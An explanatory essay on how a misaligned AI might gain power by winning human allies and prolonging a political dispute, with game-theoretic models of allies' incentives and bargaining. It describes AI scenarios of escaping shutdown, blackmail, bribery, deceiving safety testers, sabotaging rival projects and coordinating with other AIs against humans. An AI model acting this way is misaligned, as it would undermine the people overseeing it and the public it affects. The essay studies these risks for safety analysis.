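# How a Misaligned AI Could Gain Power Through Human Allies, and Why a Long Political Fight Over It Could Be Lost

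## What the claim says and where it comes from

Developers train modern artificial intelligence systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet reliably tell what goals a finished system has learned. Much of the writing on AI risk therefore starts from the concern that a very capable system might end up with goals its makers did not intend, and act on them. The best-known accounts describe a sudden takeover in which the AI hides its intentions, becomes far more capable than people, and overpowers them before they can respond. In a less familiar account, the AI gains power through politics.

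The scenario begins when a company finds signs that one of its AI systems is pursuing goals of its own. The signs are ambiguous. Firms make money with the system, a government relies on it for an edge over a rival, and many ordinary users have grown fond of it. Some of these people oppose switching it off, and the AI encourages them with favours, arguments and perhaps threats. Society divides over whether the system is dangerous. The dispute goes through courts and elections for years, while the AI's abilities grow and more of the economy comes to depend on it, until the people who want to stop it no longer can.

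The argument depends mostly on its claim about time. Societies often debate a danger for years before acting on it, so a long debate is fatal only if the AI's opponents become worse off with each month it continues.

### Terms

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its makers and the people it affects want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, define misalignment more narrowly, as conflict with the designers' intentions alone, so a system that faithfully serves a malicious owner counts as aligned, though they still consider it dangerous. A misaligned AI need not be malicious or conscious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry mainly about harm as a by-product, for instance when a system consumes resources that people need.

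Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction because these help with many goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an AI managing a company's supply chain, which could find that more resources and fewer interruptions help it do the job, even if it has no desire to dominate. The same work cites an experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place. This behavior is very different from cultivating a senator as an ally. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on power-seeking in 2023 and, according to Rendall and colleagues, thought extreme confidence in either direction was unjustified.

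An ally is a person or organisation that helps or protects the AI for their own reasons, whether or not they know they are doing so. A shareholder who lobbies against a shutdown is an ally, even if she has never thought about the AI's goals. To gain allies on purpose, an AI would need strategic skill, meaning the ability to plan, persuade, negotiate and predict opponents over long periods in the real world.

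Takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not humans, decide the future and humans cannot reverse it. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is enough superiority to overcome all opposition combined. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, adds a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to threaten a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people. The lower threshold matters here because an AI that could not beat everyone might still be too dangerous to attack, especially if a state or a large company protected it.

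An AI self-improves when it helps increase its own abilities by doing research, building successors or gaining computing power. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) describes the extreme case, an "intelligence explosion" in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one again, until human intelligence is far behind. For the political argument to hold, the AI's position only has to improve faster than society resolves its disagreements.

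A loss condition is a state from which humanity will probably lose control, even if nothing has visibly been lost yet. People could still prevent a takeover at this stage, but the odds are against them. The point of no return is the later moment after which human efforts can no longer realistically prevent one.

### Where the argument comes from

No single text sets out the whole argument. Its parts come from several writers, most of whom were heading somewhere else.

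The deadline comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, who published *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) on the forum LessWrong. Kokotajlo argued that people working on AI risk should plan around the day they can no longer reduce that risk significantly, which could come years before any AI visibly rules. In the first of his three examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers will release their own before anyone can convince them of the danger. In the second, fairly weak AIs have spread through the economy and are making so much money that people protecting their profits put up too much political opposition to slowing down. In the third, AI persuasion tools have left public debate so tribal that no government or AI project can take the risk seriously. The second and third examples are political defeats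 that don't require a scheming AI.

One reader objected in the comments that a point of no return is not a fact about the world, because a falling ball has one only relative to the strength of the net available to catch it. Kokotajlo agreed, and pointed out that the post had defined the point relative to a "we" with some present influence. A government that can seize data centres therefore has a later point of no return than researchers who can only publish, and anyone who declares the fight lost has to say whose efforts they have counted. Another reader argued the opposite about delay, writing that people today are trying to shape outcomes they cannot see, and that in later years they will know more and be able to do more.

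Another objection was that an AI able to build self-replicating machines would not bother with politics, which is slow. Kokotajlo answered that this depends on how quickly AI passes through the range of human ability. If that takes months or years, political control may bring an AI resources and security for a time, though he agreed that advanced technology would decide the final outcome. A long political fight is therefore plausible only at intermediate speeds, because an AI that improves very fast has no use for one, and slow enough progress gives people time to settle the argument and act.

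Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, gives the fullest account of how AIs could recruit human allies. Karnofsky asks whether AIs with no more than human-level ability could defeat humanity, leaving aside why they would attack. He starts by estimating how many copies could run. Suppose that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The hardware used for training could then supply 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more machines.

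Such a population runs on servers that people can switch off, but human allies could help protect it. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could recruit allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, or through genuine promises that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. Allies could hold property and servers in their own names, so the authorities would see only lawful human property. The AIs might also pressure political leaders or company heads, or make a deal with a government. Once they had a protected base, outsiders might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Everyone could see that the AIs there were gathering resources and doing some unethical things, while "the full scale and nature of the threat could easily remain ambiguous."

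That is the closest Karnofsky comes to describing a drawn-out public dispute. The human allies in his post mostly provide cover for a military build-up. By "defeat" he means that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, and he specifically excludes subtle manipulation. He also explicitly assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another to do it. If some of them had other goals, or informed on the rest, several hundred million copies would be much less of a threat.

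The argument made by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, depends even less on allies. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that an AI could get outside help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people, and they compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They cite the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model prone to flattery, as a hint of what an AI could do if it were actually trying to win supporters. But in their view, a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Such helpers would carry out tasks and would not have to win a vote or delay a bill.

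The idea of a company protecting an AI appears earlier, in Sotala's 2018 collection of scenarios. In one of them, Google grows more powerful by following the advice of a strategy AI, and takes increasingly questionable steps until society can no longer stop it. Meanwhile, code written by the AI quietly sabotages other AI projects. Sotala also describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation but in practice runs it. Its advice has never been wrong, so employees who have been neither bribed nor converted follow it rather than risk their jobs.

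*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, another LessWrong post, offers a reason an AI might choose this route over force. It describes an AI that runs only in a single large data centre and cannot copy itself elsewhere without severe losses of ability. Such an AI has a great deal to lose from a failed attempt, so seizing infrastructure looks like a bad bet and influencing people looks better. This reasoning depends on the hardware, because an AI that could copy itself freely would have less reason to be patient.

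Scott Alexander's essay *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten and drawing on conversations with Kokotajlo, centres on the shifting balance of power between humans and AIs. (CCF is the Compute-Centric Framework, Tom Davidson's forecast of fast but continuous AI progress.) Human power starts high relative to AI power and declines. Rival groups bring in AIs to get ahead of each other, much as some native rulers invited in Europeans, and they cannot coordinate to stop, partly because nobody is sure which AIs are misaligned. Alexander finds some comfort in the decline being gradual, because that brings more warnings and lets people recover from their first mistakes, although he expects the whole decline to take only three or four years.

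The essay also raises the idea of an amnesty, in which a misaligned AI that turns itself in receives some of what it wants. Kokotajlo's main doubt was whether humans would keep their side of the deal, and an AI that expected them to break it would stay hidden. This is a commitment problem, because both sides would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it later.

The closest thing to a complete version of the claim is a work of fiction, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It builds on AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Kokotajlo now works. In one of AI 2027's two endings, a misaligned system named Agent-4 accepts being shut down. The 2026 scenario describes what happens if it resists. American tests of Agent-4 give ambiguous results, and the President orders the shutdown anyway, but copies have already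 escaped. Agent-4 releases itself for anyone to download and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them against a superpower that is leaving them behind. The United States responds with sanctions for governments that harbour Agent-4 and offers a share of its computing power to those that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and begin using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks.

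In this scenario, the AI has allies with their own motives, the evidence is disputed, and the world is divided. Yet delay hurts the AI, because the United States has far more computing power and a better-behaved AI that would soon surpass it. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner system put their chance of takeover at only 10 percent, help bring on a crisis within weeks, and settle for a bargain that leaves them three-quarters of outer space. Kokotajlo commented that events felt a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. A story is weak evidence about the future, but this one separates the assumption that an AI can win powerful allies from the assumption that it would benefit from a long dispute. The first can hold without the second if the other side has a stronger AI that it can trust.

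Rendall and colleagues make the claim in a recent academic article on the race between the United States and China. They suggest that a superintelligence might persuade people to leave it plugged in, and they quote a 2016 suggestion by Lukas Gloor that it could offer its services to foreign governments with little to lose. They argue that the only chance to stop such a system would come before it became superintelligent. If they are right, any delay while its abilities are still rising is dangerous. They also point out that mutual fear could give both humans and AI a reason to strike first, in which case the fight might be short.

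### Three neighbouring scenarios

A sudden takeover by force leaves no time for a public dispute. In the other ending of AI 2027, the AI deceives the American government until there are enough robots that it no longer needs people, and then releases a bioweapon.

In a coup by humans using AI, people are in charge, at least at first. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a head of state or company chief could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Plotters have always needed human followers, and AI would remove that need, whereas the misaligned AI in the political argument seeks human followers because it cannot act alone. The two scenarios can also combine. Forethought notes that plotters might unwittingly use a misaligned AI, succeed for a while, and then lose power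 to it.

Gradual disempowerment, the last related idea, requires no AI that seeks power. As AI takes over work in the economy, culture and government, institutions stop depending on human participation, and voting and consumer choice lose their influence over them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts of gradual disempowerment, contrasts them with the older picture of AI systems rapidly seizing control. From outside, the early stages of gradual disempowerment could look the same as a misaligned AI gaining power through human allies, because a company fighting to keep a profitable AI running behaves the same way whether or not the AI is seeking its protection. But finding the misaligned system and shutting it down would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, though it would end the danger from that system.

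## The argument step by step

The political argument comes down to six premises:

1. An AI has long-term goals that conflict with what people want.
2. It can offer or threaten things that people care about.
3. Enough people and organisations side with it to affect what society does.
4. Its opponents cannot act quickly without the help of those people and organisations.
5. While the dispute continues, the AI grows stronger relative to its opponents.
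6. By the time society agrees to stop it, nobody can.

*Humanity vs AGI Will Never Look Like Humanity vs AGI to Humanity*, a LessWrong essay by Thane Ruthenis (2023), makes most of these points together. Ruthenis thinks an AI would need to be only slightly smarter than people to win this way, and that one at the level of a human genius might manage it. Companies already connect their systems to the internet and the economy, so the AI would start with a foothold and could gradually turn it into autonomy.

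*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a broader argument, also in six premises, for expecting an AI catastrophe by 2070. Its fifth premise is that power-seeking by some AI systems will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and the political argument is one account of how that could happen. Carlsmith put the chance of the catastrophe at about 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. Both figures cover every route to it, including many that involve no politics. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed as one of three questions the book leaves open.

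The premises depend on one another to different degrees. An AI's goals are separate from how much it can offer people, since a badly misaligned system might be useless and a very persuasive one might be aligned. But an AI that can offer a lot will probably find supporters, and if they own the servers or control votes in a legislature, its opponents will be slow to act. Abilities that make an AI attractive to allies may also help it improve itself. So it would be wrong to estimate the probability of each premise separately and multiply the results. If six premises are independent and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold is 26 percent. If three of them nearly always hold whenever the other three do, the chance is about 51 percent. Carlsmith deals with this by estimating the probability of each of his premises assuming the earlier ones are true.

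The argument needs all six premises, but it is weakened most if the AI does not grow stronger relative to its opponents. Its opponents could then lose every early vote and still win later, even if half the legislature sided with the AI for twenty years. If the AI's abilities double each year but so do those of its opponents' AI systems, the AI gains no advantage from the delay. Without the first premise, by contrast, much of the danger would remain in the form of gradual disempowerment.

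### Usefulness

An AI that does good work gains supporters without trying to. Carlsmith illustrates why people would find such a system hard to refuse by imagining that scientists engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or plan military campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about helping and would seize power if that got them more food. Then a pandemic creates enormous pressure to let them design the vaccine. A senate candidate who turns down their campaign advice loses to one who takes it. Each new use gives the chimpanzees some influence outside the laboratory, and eventually they come across an opportunity to take more.

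Carlsmith thinks this pull could work even on people who know or strongly suspect that the AI would seek power in some circumstances. The AI gets money, access to decisions, and customers who don't want to lose it. Each government also has a reason to keep it running while a rival government has something similar. This support lasts as long as the AI's work is good and nobody else can do it as well for the same price.

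Exposure does a misaligned AI little harm when people depend on it, because it remains just as useful to them. Suppose a hospital relies on an AI to read its scans, and a newspaper reports that the system has worrying goals. The system still reads scans as accurately as it did the day before. Even if the hospital believes the report, it may need a replacement before it can stop using the system.

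For the same reason, an AI can be useful without deceiving anyone. An investigator who looks into its dealings with the hospital will find an invoice and a satisfied customer, but no bribe or forged document to take to court. The AI's critics have to ask patients and doctors to give up an obvious benefit because of a danger they can't see, so this kind of support is the hardest to oppose. Good work also doesn't show that the AI has good goals. A reader of Ruthenis's essay pointed out that aligned and misaligned systems would probably take similar first steps, since influence helps both. Another replied that an aligned AI would hold back wherever gaining power caused conflict, so the two should differ in at least some visible cases.

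People also stop checking AI output. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects managers to examine it carefully at first, then drop the checks for efficiency after months or years in which nothing needed correcting. Firms and countries that keep checking lose ground to those that stop. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, trace human disempowerment to incremental changes like these.

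A short story from the eighth AI Safety Camp, a research programme, illustrates how an AI might gain power through human allies. A company called MegaAI builds an assistant, Friendlyface, that passes every test. The safety team warns that a system which knew it was being tested would also pass, and managers give the team four weeks to prove that the assistant is deceiving them. The team can't, so the company releases it. Users adore it, and one says it prevented his suicide. Officials worry about MegaAI's power but value the military intelligence and the economic lead over China, and bureaucratic delay, infighting and the company's lobbyists hinder their attempts at oversight. The directors end up as figureheads who approve the assistant's suggestions. In the story, the burden of proof falls on the people who want to stop, which is realistic enough for a commercial product. The story also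 assumes intense competition and no effective regulation, and it was not intended as a prediction.

Two things limit how much power a misaligned AI can gain by being useful. First, it has to behave well to be useful at all. Carlsmith notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and nobody will knowingly keep buying a system that steals from its users. This rules out AIs that seek power crudely, but not those patient enough to wait. The second limit is competition. A reader of Ruthenis's essay asked why people wouldn't train competing AIs that "don't take a cut" of power and money for themselves. If they could, the misaligned AI's customers would switch, and it would lose its support without a political fight. Matthew Barnett, a critic of the usual AI risk arguments, answered that people would try this at first and then settle for slightly power-seeking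 AIs, because those would still be a great deal. The disagreement is about how hard it is to build a safer AI that is equally capable, which is a technical question that politics cannot settle.

### Payment

An AI with money can hire people for tasks that it cannot do itself or in its own name. Carlsmith says that it could pay some people to do illegal work, and that the amount of money it could raise would depend on its starting position and its competitors. Money can also buy political influence. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) notes that wealthy people and firms have long increased their power by lobbying politicians with selected information, funding misleading research and manipulating the legal system, and that AIs that control large resources could do the same.

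The ally accepts for the money and may not know who is paying. Because the law does not let an AI own property or sign contracts, it would often have to act through people. One reader of Ruthenis's essay predicted that the people who acted for an AI most effectively would hide how much it was directing them.

Paid support lasts until the money stops or someone else offers more. It is also easier to break than support based on usefulness, because payments leave records. A bank can freeze an account, a prosecutor can offer immunity to the first person who talks, and a lobbyist who learns that the client is an escaped AI may quit to protect their career. Openly paid support is harder to break because there is no secret to uncover. If an AI company employs 10,000 people in a district, the district's representative will defend the company, and this kind of payment is hard to distinguish from usefulness.

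### Blackmail

Blackmail gets a particular person to do a particular thing, such as sign a document or postpone an inspection. The victim complies because refusing looks worse. This can work on people no salary would tempt, and a few of them in the right positions might matter more than thousands of customers.

Blackmail is poorly suited to a long political fight. The victim wants to escape and has good reason to look for help. Each new demand shows that meeting the last one did not end the matter, which strengthens the case for confessing. The threat also works only while the secret is kept. If a minister goes to the police, the AI loses the minister and its opponents gain clear evidence of a crime with a named victim. The political argument depends on their lacking that kind of evidence. An AI that wanted to keep its intentions in doubt would therefore use blackmail rarely, or save it for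 a moment when a short delay would decide the outcome.

### Promises about the future

An AI with little money can still promise people a share of what it will have later. Carlsmith's examples are wealth, power, health and happiness. The AI pays nothing up front for these promises, and they could attract people who would take risks that no employee would.

Suppose helping the AI would bring someone legal danger and lost friends, which they count as a loss of 10, and the AI promises a reward they value at 100 if it wins. They think the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 20 percent chance of keeping its word. The promise is then worth 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, so it makes sense to refuse. If the chance of winning rises to 60 percent, the promise is worth 12, which is more than the loss. This kind of support tends to come late, from people joining what looks like the winning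 side, and it could collapse after one serious setback.

The 20 percent is the weaker part of the offer because of a commitment problem: once the AI has won, it no longer needs its helpers and could break its promise. It can make the promise more believable by delivering the reward in instalments, or by treating early allies well where later ones can see it. A promise to cure a disease is easier to believe than a promise of high office, because the AI can show its progress. But curing a disease is really just another way of being useful. Promising people positions under AI rule is also risky because anyone who reveals the offer reveals the plan.

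Some people might help without being offered anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions people who believe that humans should have less control over AI, and others who may want to remove restrictions on ethical grounds as emotional attachments to AI systems grow stronger. It is very uncertain how common such motives are and whether these people could do much. Carlsmith points out that an AI seeking influence would have reason to appeal to moral concern about its treatment whether or not the concern was justified, and he expects it sometimes would be. Exposure is less damaging here than with payment or blackmail, because someone who believes that an AI is the victim of an injustice may take a report of its misconduct as one more accusation against it.

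### The allies' dilemma

These allies could bring a takeover closer without wanting one, even if each of them acts sensibly. Suppose there are 20 factions, which might be companies, parties or governments. Each gains 5 by supporting the AI, but each supporter also adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which every faction would lose 200.

A faction deciding whether to join compares its gain of 5 with its own expected loss from the added risk, which is 1 percent of 200, or 2. Joining leaves it 3 better off, however many others have joined, so all 20 join. The chance of disaster is then 20 percent, which gives each faction an expected loss of 40. Even with the gain of 5, each is 35 worse off than if none had joined.

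In general, if the gain is *g*, the added probability is *p*, the loss is *L* and there are *N* factions, a faction joins when *g* is greater than *pL*, but universal support leaves everyone better off only when *g* is greater than *NpL*. Here those thresholds are 2 and 40, and any gain between them produces the dilemma. Carlsmith makes the same point without algebra when he compares deploying risky AI to emitting carbon. He adds that the dangers of AI might be more immediate for the people deciding, which would make them more careful, and that competition hasn't ruined safety in some industries, such as pharmaceuticals.

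The factions could agree to refuse. In this example an agreement among only three of them already pays, since each member gives up 5 and avoids 6. The trouble is keeping a larger agreement together:

| Factions that refuse | Chance of disaster | Result for each refuser | Result for each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none refuse | −35 |
| 3 | 17% | −34 | −29 |
| 4 | 16% | −32 | −27 |
| 10 | 10% | −20 | −15 |
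| 20 | 0% | 0 | none support |

A member of a four-faction agreement gets −32. If it leaves and the other three continue to refuse, it gets −29, so it leaves. A member of a three-faction agreement might stay, because if it left, the other two would have no reason to continue refusing, and it would get −35 instead of −34. Voluntary refusal might therefore reduce the risk from 20 percent to 17 percent, but no further. An enforceable penalty works much better, since any fine above 3 makes refusal the best choice for all 20 factions, and 3 is small compared with a loss of 35 each. But the fine requires a law and someone to collect it, and the factions that would have to pass the law are the ones that gain from supporting the AI.

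The result depends on how the risk grows as supporters join. If everyone knew that the fifteenth supporter would make the disaster certain, fourteen factions could join safely, and the fifteenth would refuse because it would gain 5 and lose 200. But if nobody knows where the limit is, and it is equally likely to be anywhere from the first supporter to the hundredth, each additional supporter adds exactly 1 percentage point of risk, as in the original example. Uncertainty about the limit is therefore enough to make factions take a risk they would otherwise avoid. Better measurement could help by reducing that uncertainty. Persuasion could also help, since a faction that thought its own support added 3 points of risk would expect to lose 6, more than the 5 it would gain, and would stay out.

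The AI may not even need to pay every faction 5. In *Contracts and Externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2003) study a principal who offers contracts to several agents, where an agent who refuses is worse off when fewer others remain free. The principal first makes good offers to several agents at once, then approaches the rest one by one with offers close to the worst they could expect if they held out. If the principal can return to the same agents repeatedly, they can hold it off for a time in some outcomes, but they must eventually give in. The delay can grow without limit as the agents become more patient, though they still end up clearly worse off than if all had stayed free.

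This would describe an AI whose first corporate customers get generous terms and whose last ones sign because their competitors already have. It fits less well when a customer can comfortably refuse, as a government might if it can buy a similar system elsewhere. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) shows that separate deals between one principal and many agents can be inefficient because each deal affects people outside it, and that the source of the inefficiency changes when the offers are private. Neither model is about AI, and both assume that the parties will honour their contracts, but an ally of a misaligned AI cannot count on the AI to do so.

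### Why opponents would be slow

The AI's human allies matter only if the people who want to stop it need their cooperation. If one official can order a shutdown and the order works, the AI's popularity doesn't matter. Carlsmith notes that some decisions like this, such as a product recall, can be quick. Ruthenis expects a decision to shut down the AI to be slow, for two reasons.

The first is that the threat would never look certain. People hesitate to call an ambulance for a strange feeling in the chest because they might be wrong and look foolish. An AI gathering power would always have a respectable explanation for its actions. Ruthenis thinks collective action would differ greatly between a society that is 90 percent confident of the danger and one that is 99 percent confident. Officials would take measured steps, because drastic ones could end their careers if the alarm proved false.

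The other reason is that people would not respond as a single group. Ruthenis suggests that if the AI's existence became a major partisan issue, the AI would immediately have about half of American politicians on its side. If it failed in one country, it could offer tactics and information to dictators elsewhere in return for sanctuary. It would lobby against proposed laws and answer hostile campaigns with better propaganda. He puts the point of no return at the moment when the AI's efforts to gain influence begin to outdo its opponents' efforts to limit it, even slightly.

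That seems too early. Political movements often have the upper hand for a few years and then lose it. A small margin becomes irreversible only if it leads to a larger one, so Ruthenis is already assuming that the AI keeps gaining power relative to its opponents. And if half of the politicians side with the AI, the other half oppose it and control some committees, some courts and perhaps the next government. Whether they could do enough in time depends on what a shutdown requires. Closing one data centre owned by one company is much easier than removing copies that customers in forty countries run on their own machines.

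### Which side other AIs would take

The AI's opponents would have AI systems of their own. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that this would not create a balance of power, but his argument depends on the assumption that the AIs would coordinate against humans. That assumption needs a defence, because an AI with strange goals has no obvious reason to side with an AI whose strange goals differ from its own rather than with humans who make it a good offer.

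Carlsmith's later report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines several possible reasons why AIs with different goals might cooperate in a takeover. They might find it worthwhile to work together and divide the results. Their goals might resemble one another more than they resemble human goals, so that each would rather see another AI in power than humans. Or some AIs might value AI takeover for its own sake, regardless of who benefits. Carlsmith treats these as possibilities that deserve attention, and says that if AIs with different goals coordinate easily by default, humans trying to keep power have a big problem.

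How many sides there are depends partly on where an AI's goals come from. Alexander's essay imagines between three and ten companies that can train the largest models. If the original training fixes a model's deepest values, all copies of one company's model might act as a single faction, and a handful of factions could make treaties that left humans out. If later adjustments matter more, the AI that runs missile defence and the one that directs traffic could have different goals even though both began as the same model, and humans would have more room to bargain. *How to Count AIs* (2026) illustrates the second possibility with two copies of Anthropic's Claude model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. It is hard to say whether they would cooperate or compete. Unsure of each other's intentions, they would give each other no more authority than necessary, as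 people do in business.

Humans have some advantages in making deals. They can write a contract and have a court enforce it, whereas AIs plotting a takeover plan to break the law and deceive people, so their partners have little reason to trust them. Revolutionaries who win together often turn on each other afterwards for much the same reason. Humans might also need only one AI to inform on the others, and a few people with money could make it an offer without waiting for all of humanity to agree. An AI that gains little from additional resources might accept a fairly modest one.

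On the other side, an AI that wants as much as possible will not accept a modest offer, and humans seem unlikely to offer a large share of all future resources. They may offer nothing. AIs that cannot trust each other's promises could still try to ensure that each keeps some bargaining power after a takeover. An informer also has to be believed. If two very capable systems accuse each other of plotting, people may not follow the technical arguments well enough to decide which one is lying, although catching copies of a system in the act of escaping would give them evidence that is easier to judge than a theory about its intentions.

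One reader of Ruthenis's essay suggested a related safeguard, which was to use many AIs of different origins, because they would be unlikely to fail in the same way or coordinate a betrayal. The reply was that the most powerful systems would probably all be copies of one AI or adjusted versions of the same base model. If so, diversity would have to be a deliberate policy, and it could be expensive, since the second-best model costs money to maintain and does the work less well.

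The political argument does not require AIs to conspire. A misaligned AI with human allies could succeed if other AIs merely stayed neutral, or if its opponents distrusted them too much to use them. Humans and AIs could also be on both sides, with an escaped system working for one government against another government and its AIs. Alexander's essay compares humans in such a world to Native Americans, whose legal rights survive today partly because other groups fear that a government able to remove those rights could remove anyone's. Humans might be safe as long as some factions of AIs had a similar fear, a possibility Alexander calls the wild card. Kokotajlo gave only about a 5 percent chance to a future in which misaligned AIs controlled most of the economy and still found it useful to keep human laws and institutions.

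### Correction

The last premise is that society acts too late. Carlsmith is less sure of this than most people who write about the danger. He thinks we would probably see weaker systems lie, escape test environments or take resources without permission, and that people would contain many of these attempts. Serious incidents could then lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, including some that seem unthinkable today. Nuclear accidents greatly reduced nuclear power use in countries such as the United States, and societies have mostly held back from human cloning for ethical reasons. People would also have better tools for detecting and restraining a misaligned AI than they had in 2021.

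Carlsmith gives three reasons why this might not be enough. First, developers might notice a problem without solving it, training away the visible behaviour while leaving the goals unchanged. A system punished for lying, for example, might learn to tell only lies that nobody catches. Second, more capable systems would be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so incidents could become rarer as the danger grew. Third, some developers would continue anyway, for profit or for power. Similarly, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about global warming in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote.

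These reasons apply much more to some kinds of support than to others. Blackmail or theft gives the public an incident to react to. If an AI gains its position by doing good work at a fair price, there may be no incident for an inquiry to investigate. Karnofsky makes a similar point about timing by comparing it to revolutions, in which people avoid hopeless attacks and then move quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. However, an AI has to avoid every revealing mistake for years, across millions of copies in different situations, while its opponents need only a few good cases.

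### Sharing power

Society might also decide that correcting an AI isn't worth it and let the AI keep some of what it has gained. Carlsmith considers arrangements in which humans share power with misaligned systems or confine them to a limited area. He thinks the situation would probably be dire by then. An AI with long-term goals would continue to aim for more, and it would have opportunities to get it as long as it remained present.

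A more hopeful contributor to *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects an advanced AI to find many ways to benefit from humans before it concludes that hostility is best. The contributor compares some of these arrangements to domestication, with the AI looking after people much as a farmer looks after animals. That would avoid a slaughter, but it would still be a takeover in the sense used here, since humans could not reverse it.

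Barnett, in the comments on Ruthenis's essay, expects people to tolerate a gradual loss of control because they get so much in return. They would pass laws to slow it but not stop it, and once AIs had legal rights, replacing them would no longer be an option. He does not regard this as a disaster, except perhaps in the very long run. The commenter who had asked about competing AIs replied that the loss would be more like "a one time hair cut" than a continuing decline. For example, a single loss of 10 percent would leave humans with 90 percent of their influence, while losing 5 percent of what remains every year would leave them with 36 percent after twenty years and 8 percent after fifty.

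The same commenter suggested deals that would keep the loss small. A company could promise its AIs between 2 and 10 percent of its shares, payable later if investigators with better tools found that the AIs had not tried to cheat. An AI that gave credible evidence of unintended long-term preferences could receive 1 percent and then shut down until people knew how to run it safely. Such a deal would appeal to an AI that expects to lose a fight, but much less to one with powerful allies and improving prospects. Kokotajlo's doubt about an amnesty applies here too.

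## Formal models of conflict, bargaining and delay

Political scientists have long studied a similar problem: why states sometimes go to war when a deal would have left both better off. Their standard account, the bargaining model of war, comes from James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) developed the part about promises that nobody can rely on. The model gives good reasons why a growing AI and the people who fear it might fail to reach a deal, but it is less helpful in explaining why those people would wait.

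### Why fighting is wasteful and still happens

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. A war gives the winner the whole pot but destroys a fraction *c* of it. If A's chance of winning is *p*, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *c*) to A on average and (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) to B. These add up to 1 − *c*, so a peaceful deal always has an extra *c* to share. With equal chances and 20 percent of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from a war, and both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If A's chance of winning falls to 30 percent, the range shifts to between 0.24 and 0.44, so A gets less from a deal but still does better than by fighting.

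A deal can fail because the sides disagree about who would win. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize and each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent, each expects fighting to yield 56 percent of the prize on average, and no split gives both sides that much. With that level of destruction, no deal is acceptable to both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent.

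A deal can also fail when both sides know the exact odds of winning a war, if those odds are about to change. Suppose humans and an AI divide a pot of 1 this year and another next year, and a war this year would settle both while destroying 20 percent of each. Humans would win a war now with 90 percent probability, but next year with only 10 percent. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most all of this year's pot, and next year their threat to fight will be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to them, so they attack.

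War leaves both sides worse off than a deal could. If the AI could make a binding promise to give humans all of this year's pot and half of next year's, humans would get 1.5 and the AI 0.5, compared with 1.44 and 0.16 from war. But next year the AI would have no reason to keep the promise, and humans know it. This is the basic form of the commitment problem. Whether it leads to war depends on how far humans' chance of winning falls. If it fell only to 60 percent, they could insist on 0.48 next year, and peace would be worth 1.48 to them, slightly more than war.

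The model predicts that the declining side attacks early, while the political argument assumes that humans, the declining side, keep putting the fight off. There are two ways to reconcile them. First, humans may not know that the odds are about to change. If they expected their odds to stay at 90 percent, they would accept 0.75 of this year's pot and expect the same next year, for a total of 1.5. The next year, the AI could cut their share to 0.08, leaving them with a total of 0.83. Second, "humans" may not act as one player. A company that makes its money from the AI can block an early attack even if the attack is in most people's interest, as in the allies' dilemma.

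### Applying the model to AIs and humans

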